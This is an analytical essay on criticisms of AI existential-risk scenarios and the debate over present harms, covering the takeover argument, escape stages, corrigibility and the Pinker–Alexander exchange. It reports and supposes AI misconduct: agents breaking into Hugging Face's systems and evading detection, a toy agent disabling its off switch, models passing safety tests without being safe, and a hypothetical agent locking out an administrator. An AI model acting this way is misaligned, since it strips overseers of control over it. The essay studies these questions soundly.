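# Criticism of AI Existential-Risk Scenarios and the Case for Focusing on Present Harms

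## The scenarios and the criticism of them

Some AI researchers warn that a future AI system could escape human control and end human life, or leave humanity permanently powerless. Other researchers, along with philosophers, journalists and campaigners, reject the warning or object to the attention it gets. Many of them would rather governments and scientists dealt with the harm AI does to people now. An opinion piece in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. An essayist in Prospect adds lost jobs, the energy use of data centres and the power that society's infatuation with AI gives to one industry.

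An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, that humanity would survive. Present harms are harms that AI systems now in use already cause, or will predictably cause within a few years. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a category that overlaps with these, called accumulative risk. It is the risk that many smaller AI harms together weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock.

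Writers on both sides blur these terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that Yoshua Bengio, a leading scientist who warns of these dangers, apparently treats "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. They find that Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticises the focus on such dangers, does much the same with "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". The difference matters because someone who shows that AI could help a terrorist build a biological weapon has shown a catastrophic risk, but needs a further argument to show a risk of extinction.

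### The takeover argument

AI might contribute to extinction through people, who could misuse it or have an accident with it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and colleagues, who took a system for designing medicines and got it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Most of the dispute, though, concerns a takeover by the AI system itself. The standard argument for that possibility has five steps:

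1. Goals are hard to specify. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people want from a powerful system, and a system that pursues an incomplete instruction can do harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and then could not eat, because his food turned to gold.
2. Very different goals call for the same means. A system that someone has switched off achieves nothing, so staying on helps with almost any task. So do money, computing power, greater ability and a goal that nobody can alter. The name for this is instrumental convergence: the thesis that most final goals give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a command line.)
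3. Capability may rise quickly. An AI system that is good at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do the same again, faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Its end product would be a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive fields.
4. The system resists correction. Its operators discover in use that it is not doing what they meant, and they try to shut it down or change its goal. Either step would stop it from reaching the goal it has, so it has reason to prevent both.
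5. Humans lose control. A superintelligence could foresee what its operators will try, exploit flaws in computer systems that nobody else has found, and talk people round. Once it acts against human interests, no one can stop it.

The standard example is the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs metal, energy and factories, and it needs its operators not to switch it off. If it is capable enough, it takes what it needs, and people die because they are in the way or because their bodies contain usable material.

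Badly specified goals, instrumental convergence and resistance to correction could all appear in systems far weaker than a superintelligence, but the result would be an accident that engineers could clean up. Only the rapid rise in capability would turn that accident into an extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues make the last step of the argument conditional on it. Critics therefore focus mostly on two claims: that a machine would acquire a drive to preserve itself, and that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit.

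### The popular picture, escape and self-awareness

In films, by contrast, a machine becomes conscious, turns on its makers and escapes its server. The *Prospect* essay traces this story from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which workers made on a factory production line rebel and wipe out humanity, and then to Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

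The takeover argument does not require an AI to awaken, hate people or escape. People who find it convincing have long held that a machine could kill everyone without malice, as the journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, and the paperclip example is meant to illustrate this. One of the best-known scenarios is "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) summarises its darker ending, in which the AI system gets into position by looking safe and useful. It waits until its makers seem to have solved alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that match human ones. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then, in 2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people obstruct its expansion.

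Escape is still one way in which operators could lose control, and it is the way that laboratories can most easily test. Two more terms are necessary here. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds a copy and enough computers can run it. A test environment, or sandbox, is a set of computers that engineers mean to seal off from the outside and in which they train or evaluate a model. "Escape" can then refer to any of five stages:

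1. Exceeding instructions. A user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and it also deletes files in another.
2. Reaching outside systems. An agent in a test environment finds a gap in the network settings and logs in to another company's computer.
3. Copying the weights out. The agent uploads a complete copy of its own weights to a rented server.
4. Sustaining itself there. The copy runs on that server, and it earns or steals the money for the monthly bill.
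5. Resisting removal. The hosting company shuts the server down, but further copies are already running elsewhere.

News reports tend to use the same word for all five stages. An agent can exceed its instructions daily without ever having access to its own weights, so frequent trouble at the early stages is weak evidence about the last ones. A system could also go through all five stages without killing anyone. Ordinary computer worms, which have no intelligence, have survived for years despite determined efforts to remove them.

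"Self-awareness" is just as loose a term. It can mean consciousness, which is having subjective experience, such as the feeling of a toothache. It can mean introspection, a system's ability to report its own internal states accurately. For example, a model introspects successfully if it reports low confidence in an answer and its internal workings do show uncertainty. Or it can mean situational awareness, a model's usable knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A model has some of this if it can recognize from the artificiality of a task that its developers are testing it.

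Of the three, situational awareness bears most directly on the takeover argument, because a system that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over. None of the argument's five steps involves consciousness, so a critic who shows that no chatbot has experiences has refuted the film but not the argument. Likewise, proof of machine consciousness would do little to show that a takeover is coming.

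### Four separate criticisms

Critics often make several claims at once. In an April 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and she said that the focus on extinction takes attention from "things that are really important right now". Her remarks combine a judgement of probability, a doubt about the evidence, a complaint about the effects of talking about extinction and a ranking of priorities, each of which needs its own support.

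Some critics say the scenarios are impossible or very unlikely. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told Yascha Mounk that he put the risk of extinction by AI on a par with that of aliens landing tomorrow. He did not rule it out, but he called it a "made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of films and science fiction.

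Another criticism is that the scenarios are untestable, because no observation would lead their supporters to give them up. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue this in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they first published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and open it by remarking that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. Even if this criticism is entirely fair, it does not settle how likely the scenarios are. An untestable scenario may still be true, and nobody should be confident either way. This bears directly on p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses such figures as numbers without any framework behind them, but agrees with Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic,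 that the underlying warnings should not be laughed off.

Some critics claim that talk of extinction does damage whether or not the danger is real. The most common version of this claim is the distraction argument, that such talk takes attention and resources from present harms. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for that future. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that if regulators build rules around a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists blame the reporters who invite such predictions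 as well as the people who make them. These claims concern causes and effects in newspapers, parliaments and budgets, so researchers can check many of them.

Finally, critics claim that present harms deserve priority. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on risks that are "real and here now". Records of harm can show how many people AI injures and how badly, but ranking a certain injury to thousands against an uncertain one to everybody also depends on values.

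A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in ten may also think that frightening the public produces bad law. Kaplan, who thinks the chance is tiny, names biological warfare and perhaps nuclear war as the real existential risks, and today's AI systems cause neither. In the full title of *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) accept the danger and add that present harms need discussion too. In a statement reported by VentureBeat, a policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton similarly said that both present harms and uncertain future hazards "warrant urgent attention".

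### The dispute from 2014 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the takeover argument its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had been making a similar case for years. The argument reached a wider public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed, as Communications of the ACM reported, and so did Elon Musk. The letter's web page later showed 31,810 signatures.

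Objections came within days. DAIR (2023), the research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, answered that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. The letter had cited a paper that Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were all risks, but thought the letter misdescribed them.

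In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May he and more than 350 others, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied the next day that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once.

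The journal *Nature* followed in June with an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Each man was a current or former director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Among other critics, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a messaging service, saw the danger in the companies' concentrated power. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone built one in.

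Public interest then faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* in March 2026, when people were using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Its question seemed natural then but was out of date by September. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that received worldwide attention.

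On 20 September the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", challenged Pinker to a public debate, but Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", though he granted that AI is dangerous. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of the letter by IT之家, reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that every generation of models had outdone the one before and that nobody had a compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. In a rejoinder on 23 November, Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

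## Arguments that a machine takeover is unrealistic

The takeover argument is a chain of steps, so a critic needs to refute only one of them. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with approval Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. The arithmetic partly supports him. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, should give the whole chain about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent a step, the figure is about 3 per cent.

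But the steps in a takeover scenario tend to hold or fail together, since a system far more capable than its operators would also be harder for them to correct. A takeover also needs only one system for which every step holds, and laboratories will build many. The number of steps is therefore a weak objection by itself, and critics have to show that particular steps are doubtful.

### Intelligence is not a single quantity

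Pinker's open letter to Alexander offers four arguments against the doom scenarios, and he begins with the nature of intelligence. In outline, and going by the passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, it runs:

1. Any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others.
2. Knowledge about the world also limits it, and it can gain that knowledge only by observation and experiment.
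3. So intelligence is not a quantity of power that anyone can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans and then to an all-knowing machine.

If this is right, it weakens two steps of the takeover argument: the rapid rise in capability, because there is no single capability to rise, and the loss of control, because intelligence alone would not make a system powerful.

Alexander answers that ordinary comparisons are enough. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, he writes, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and eventually the series will pass humans. He uses psychology to argue that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning here. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found a similar factor in rats and in comparisons between species of primates and birds. For AI, he cites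 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who by his account found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in models' scores on tests from grammar to software engineering. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

He grants that AI systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, but argues that if they keep improving, they should eventually overtake people even at the things they do worst. He compares Pinker's position to a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, who "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They reasoned that size is not one quantity, since a snake can be many feet long and only inches tall, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

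Pinker's forecasts about AI have not helped his case. Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. In a 2022 debate, Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker observed that models at the time could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander now credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid motion. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but thinks nobody can say where.

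Alexander has the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether AI systems can become more intelligent in general, but his evidence has limits. A common factor describes how existing models differ from one another. It may largely reflect how much data and computing power went into each, which is close to Alexander's own explanation, and it does not guarantee that every ability will keep improving at the same rate. If a fifth of the variance lies outside the factor, a system could be superb at mathematics and still have a weakness that matters greatly in a struggle with people.

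A correlation between test scores also does not answer Pinker's point about knowledge, because even a machine cleverer than any virologist would have to wait for cells to grow. How much protection this delay gives depends on how the machine tries to take power. A system that tries to break into computers can check within seconds whether an attempt has worked and can make thousands of attempts, whereas developing a new pathogen or a new kind of factory requires slow physical trials. Pinker is therefore right to reject the all-knowing machine, but a takeover would require only a system that is better than its opponents at the tasks that decide the outcome.

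History offers some support to both sides. Humans dominate other animals in large part because they are more intelligent. But a clever person alone in a forest is no match for a leopard, because human power came from tools, numbers and institutions built up over thousands of years. An AI system would start with the written record of all that and, if its operators allow, a connection to much of the machinery, but not the authority to use it. Anyone who predicts a takeover therefore has to explain how the system would turn ability into power, which a graph of rising test scores does not show.

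### Machines did not evolve to want power

LeCun argues that a machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone built one in. Humans want to survive and to dominate because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. AI systems have no such ancestry, so an AI system could have no wish to stay switched on or to rule, however intelligent it was. This argument challenges instrumental convergence, and therefore the claim that a system would resist correction.

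Pinker has long made similar arguments. A reader in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 AI Alignment Forum discussion, quotes his jibe at people who imagine that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". According to IT之家, he also argues in his letter to Alexander that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate.

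The readers on the forum thought that Pinker had missed the argument, and they were right about the lust for power, because instrumental convergence is meant to work without any drives. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing its task and 0 to anything else, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9. If disabling the switch takes effort worth 0.02, it can expect 0.98 by doing so, and it therefore disables the switch even though it has no fear of death and no interest in power.

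Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who is sceptical of the doom scenarios, bases his objection on a distinction between two things that people call goals. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, he argues that an evolved creature has goals of its own, which persist from one situation to the next and are bound up with staying alive. An AI system, by contrast, has short-sighted objectives set by somebody else and no stake in its own continuation. He gives the example of a chess engine, which single-mindedly pursues checkmate but does not mind being turned off just before the winning move.

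The chess engine example is less reassuring than it looks. The engine ignores the off switch because it can represent only the board. An agent with a command line can represent the computer it runs on and the people who might stop it, and it can sometimes act to avoid being stopped.

Boudry proposes making every objective conditional, so that a system pursues it only until further notice or until someone with authority says otherwise, and he sees no reason why that should be impossible. Doing so is difficult even in the toy example. Suppose the agent values finishing at 1 and has a 60 per cent chance of finishing if it carries on, so that carrying on is worth 0.6 to it. The designers then add a value for obeying an order to stop. If that value is 0.5, the agent still gains by avoiding the order, and if it is 1, the agent gains by provoking one. The agent is indifferent only at 0.6, and that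 figure changes whenever its chance of finishing changes. Researchers want systems to accept correction readily, a property they call corrigibility.

Developers shape a language model's goals by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than by writing the goals in code. This training produces tendencies that nobody can determine exactly, which makes it harder to guarantee the conditional clause that Boudry wants. But it also weakens the case for instrumental convergence, because a model with such tendencies may not behave like the agent in the example, which weighs every option by a single number. The thesis describes what an ideal pursuer of goals would have reason to do, and only experiments can show whether a trained model behaves that way.

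Selection could still give machines selfish goals if it operated on them as it does on animals. One of Boudry's readers argued that such selection would not require consciousness, and that agents able to write code and find servers already have the technical means for it. But copies would have to multiply and vary outside anyone's control, which is among the last stages of an escape. As long as companies decide which models to keep, selection favours whatever the companies reward. That is mostly usefulness, but it can also be the appearance of good behaviour, so a company that rewards good results on safety tests may get a model that passes them without necessarily being safe.

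Boudry and the same reader also disagree about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Boudry says there is no evidence that the agents resisted shutdown or reprogramming, and that the incident ended when the company's security team stepped in. The reader sees functional self-preservation, because the agents moved their control system between public services and kept setting up short-lived test environments to avoid detection. These accounts are compatible, because a system can evade interference during a task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and have no interest in surviving afterwards.

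Boudry concedes that the evolutionary argument does not remove one danger. Humans resist death, and a language model that learns from their writing could imitate that resistance. He would not call this genuine self-preservation, but he accepts that people might be unable to tell the difference from the system's behaviour, and he supports hard limits on agents that work for long periods without proper safeguards. An operator who cannot shut a system down has the same problem whether or not the self-preservation is genuine. Machines lack an inherited wish to dominate, which rules out the kind of villain seen in films, but they could still resist because a task demands it or because they imitate people.

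### Machines depend on people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, though not impossible, because even a superintelligent system whose goals clashed with human ones would still need electricity.

Richards and colleagues first dispute a claim often made by people who worry about superintelligence, that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. They reply that intelligence does not decide such cases. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, including many that were presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species does destroy another, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or the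 habitat. They argue that AI does none of these independently, because people supply its energy, chips and networks, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its carbon emissions depend on the people who build and power the data centres.

To do without people, an AI system would need a fully automated economy, including mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, undersea cables and the supply chains that link them. Richards and colleagues note that robotics advances much more slowly than software, which developers can copy almost instantly. Until that economy exists, a superintelligence would have as much reason to preserve humanity as humans have to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Each step towards an automated economy is also a "checkpoint" at which people can see the danger growing and intervene.

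Swoboda and colleagues turn this and similar remarks into a formal argument:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, it would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and be unable to shut it down.
3. At every checkpoint people have the opportunity to intervene.
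4. So people can prevent the disaster by making the right decisions.

Versions of the argument are much older than the essay by Richards and colleagues. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because malicious people might misuse it. Pinker wrote in a book that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one."

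Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. They say it could make money on financial markets, sway the public with persuasive content, impersonate people, and break into military networks through flaws nobody else has found. It would foresee an attempt to shut it down, and would either copy itself elsewhere or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would do serious damage.

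Part of this reply assumes what it should prove. Superintelligence is defined by cognitive performance, which cannot by itself repair a transformer. A system with money can hire people to do the repair, but then it still depends on people, as Richards and colleagues say it would. They also anticipate that a system might manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons for it. They propose preparing people for manipulation by AI, as companies already train staff to deal with fraudulent emails. Such training would help against ordinary swindlers but seems weak against a system assumed to be more persuasive than any living person.

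A more serious weakness is that an AI's dependence on humans does not give humans control. Kings depended on peasants for food and still ruled them. A superintelligence that needed human workers for fifty years would have reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues argue only against extinction, and their argument is persuasive for as long as the physical economy needs human labor. But existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which their argument hardly addresses.

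AI's dependence on people may not last, either. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines, ports and factories whether or not anyone fears AI, and each decision will look sensible on its own. In the darker ending of "AI 2027", the system is helpful and waits until it no longer needs people. Its dependence on them offers no protection if everyone believes the system is safe.

Swoboda and colleagues find more promise in the checkpoint before a superintelligence exists. Pinker's advice not to build one would work if people could recognise such a system in advance and agree not to build it, but both conditions are doubtful. New models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and researchers' explanations of a model's inner workings are sometimes plausible but wrong. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down danger. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month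 pause in 2023, no laboratory joined. That refusal is only modest evidence about the future, since companies and governments may behave differently after a serious accident than after an open letter.

Checkpoints are probably more useful as a plan than as a reassurance. Richards and colleagues describe them as red flags that would show when a hypothetical risk had become pressing, such as autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, or production that runs without people from raw material to finished goods. The plan works only if somebody watches for the flags and has the power to act on them, which is close to what many people who fear a takeover are asking for.

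### The failings that matter are human

Other critics accept that AI could do enormous damage and put the blame on people. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and they use "frailty" broadly. It covers ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, and also the limitations of whole organisations. A designer may fail to foresee a result, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may serve one party's interests. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey put many of the risks down to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI. The argument then runs:

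1. AI can cause an existential disaster only in combination with some human failing.
2. So people can reduce the risk by dealing with the relevant failings.
3. They have good reason to deal with those failings anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence and takeover.

According to this argument, takeover scenarios add nothing to the list of things to fix. Unlike the other arguments, it is compatible with every step of the takeover argument. Its proponents can even agree that goals are hard to specify and treat this as another human failing, since whoever gives a machine the wrong instruction is at fault when the machine follows it.

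Swoboda and colleagues object most strongly to the first premise. Several groups of researchers could each do careful and harmless work that becomes dangerous only when somebody combines it. A defender could call the lack of coordination between them a failing, but by that standard so is the cause of every accident in the history of technology, and the premise becomes true by definition. It would then not help a regulator, who needs to know which failings to address. Finding that out requires working through how a disaster might unfold, which is the research the argument is supposed to make unnecessary.

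The second premise is too optimistic, because identifying a weakness does not fix it. In 2019 a report for a body convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. COVID-19 emerged within months. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since the influenza outbreak of 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. If people are this bad at correcting known failings, it is unwise to rely on them to do better with a technology that, as Swoboda and colleagues stress, may allow only one attempt. Expert judgement is also fallible, since Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one of these pioneers must be badly wrong.

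The argument still has considerable merit. Careful testing, secure computers and limits on what an agent may do without permission protect against careless users and criminals, and they would also obstruct a system that was trying to escape. A government could adopt all of these measures without deciding whether a takeover is possible. However, nobody has shown that they would be enough.

### Technology spreads slowly

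Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who criticised the 2023 open letter, broadened their position in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, but think it will change the world over decades, at roughly the speed of earlier technologies.

One argument against a machine takeover is that AI systems gain influence by being used, and adoption is slower than invention. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital or a bank then has to turn it into a product that suits its work, test it, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and reorganise departments. The more dangerous the use, the longer this takes. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the plants around the new source of power. On this view, a sudden jump in an AI system's capability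 would not bring a sudden jump in its power. Institutions would also learn along the way. They normally require a system to prove itself on less important tasks before they put it in charge of important ones, so a system that pursued its goal regardless of the consequences, like the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, would fail early.

This objection to the leap from intelligence to power is stronger than Pinker's because it specifies the obstacles between the two. It also explains well why most workplaces have changed less than demonstrations of the models would suggest. If an AI takeover required people to hand over one responsibility after another, slow adoption would give them years to notice mistakes and reverse course.

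But slow adoption does not restrain an AI that acts without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems even though Hugging Face had not adopted them. Power grids, banks and water companies already run on networked computers, which a sufficiently able intruder could reach even if the owners had never bought an AI product. The damage could be very large. The insurance market Lloyd's excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks on the grounds that the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb, and it did so before the present generation of agents. Holding on to power after a disaster is much harder than causing one, however, so this reply makes a stronger case for a catastrophic risk than for an existential one.

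The trial period also has a gap, because it weeds out only systems that misbehave when little is at stake. A system that could recognise a trial might behave well throughout, and even a long and careful adoption process would then give it the access it needed to take over.

Slow change can still be dangerous. The accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller harms wear a society down, could occur even if AI spreads over decades. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the sensible response is to strengthen the things AI might strain, for example with back-up systems for essential services and better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. These measures would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor turned out to be wrong about the speed.

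### There will be no runaway self-improvement

The takeover argument depends most on a rapid rise in capability, because without it a badly specified goal leads only to an accident. Critics say that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would fade out. They argue that easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort, and that research also needs chips, electricity and experiments, which intelligence alone cannot supply.

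In a simple model, whether self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much its capability grows with further research. The model assumes that AI does all the research on its own software and that its monthly research output is proportional to its capability. The variable *r* is the number of times capability doubles each time the total research done doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of capability takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each takes only about 71 per cent as long. If the first doubling took a year, an infinite number of doublings would then take less than three and a half years, so some physical limit would stop the process first. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the explosion never happens even though the AI keeps improving itself.

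The dispute therefore depends on whether the gains from better researchers outrun the growing difficulty of the problems. Showing that AI can contribute to AI research, or that discoveries get harder, is not enough to settle it. The model also leaves out experiments, so Pinker's remark about observation applies here too. If programming takes up 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still needs the other 60 per cent. Research becomes about 1.7 times as fast, however good the AI is at programming. If AI could do 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would be ten times as fast, and it would stay at that speed until someone found a way to shorten the rest.

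For the same reason, the share of a laboratory's work that AI does is a poor measure of how close AI is to runaway self-improvement. A company's models could write nearly all of its code while its research moved only a little faster than before. A better measure would be the time between improvements of a given size, with the number of chips held constant. Laboratories keep adding chips, data and staff, so their results could speed up markedly without AI being the cause. The steady rise in models' scores that Alexander points to is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving itself, though it is good evidence that AI is improving.

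However, Alexander's central claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It assumes only that the process that made GPT-6 better than GPT-2 will keep producing better systems. If it does, systems may surpass human ability at an ordinary pace, with human researchers in charge for most of the way. Ruling out an explosion therefore excludes the scenario in which one machine leaves everyone behind within weeks, but people could still come to rely on many capable systems and gradually lose the ability to overrule them.

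The speed of improvement still matters because several of the other objections depend on it. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe are much more useful if they are decades apart, and so is the slow institutional learning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Software that improved tenfold in a month would not build a power station any faster, but it could find flaws in the computers that run existing ones before their owners had time to fix them.

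## Whether AI systems are self-aware, and whether it matters to the risk

Russell and Bostrom argue that a machine takeover could result from the competent pursuit of a badly specified goal, and their argument does not involve consciousness. Many people nevertheless dismiss a takeover because they think machines will never be conscious, and that something without an inner life cannot want to turn on its makers.

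Consciousness can add to the danger of an AI system only if it changes what the system does. Suppose a company instructs an agent to keep a website online. The agent sees in the server's logs that most outages follow a login by the administrator, so it cancels the administrator's password. The company has lost control of its own server, and the damage would be the same if the agent had feelings and issued the same commands.

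A critic can argue that self-awareness matters to the risk because long-range planning or real understanding requires consciousness. This objection is coherent, but it is a prediction about ability, which researchers can test without a theory of consciousness. For example, they can test whether a model is able to plan and carry out an attack on a computer network.

Consciousness would also matter a great deal because a system that could suffer might deserve people's concern, and its owners might hesitate to delete it. They might hesitate just as much if they wrongly believed that it suffered, so the belief alone could make a dangerous system harder to switch off.

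Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers arguing against environmental alarm, doubt that AI is close to consciousness and are sceptical of talk about p(doom). They still hold that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware or even autonomous. They explain the break-in at Hugging Face without supposing that the agents had a will. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents used the same tactics when they met tasks they could not solve. Even without rebellion, a learned habit of getting round obstacles could be dangerous in a more capable system.

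### Talk of will and desire

The critics have a better case against the way people describe AI systems. The Breakthrough Journal objects to talk of AI civilisations, machine consciousness and models' desires, and notes that critics have used such talk to dismiss the accompanying warnings.

People readily describe machines as if they had minds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall Heider and Simmel's classic psychology experiment, in which participants watched triangles and circles move about a screen and described a scene of pursuit, fear and escape. They also discuss the ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which users credited with understanding on the basis of superficial cues. Grammar adds to the effect, since a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program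 the role of a speaker. When experts describe what a system intends or understands, they too assume that it can intend or understand, which is the point in dispute.

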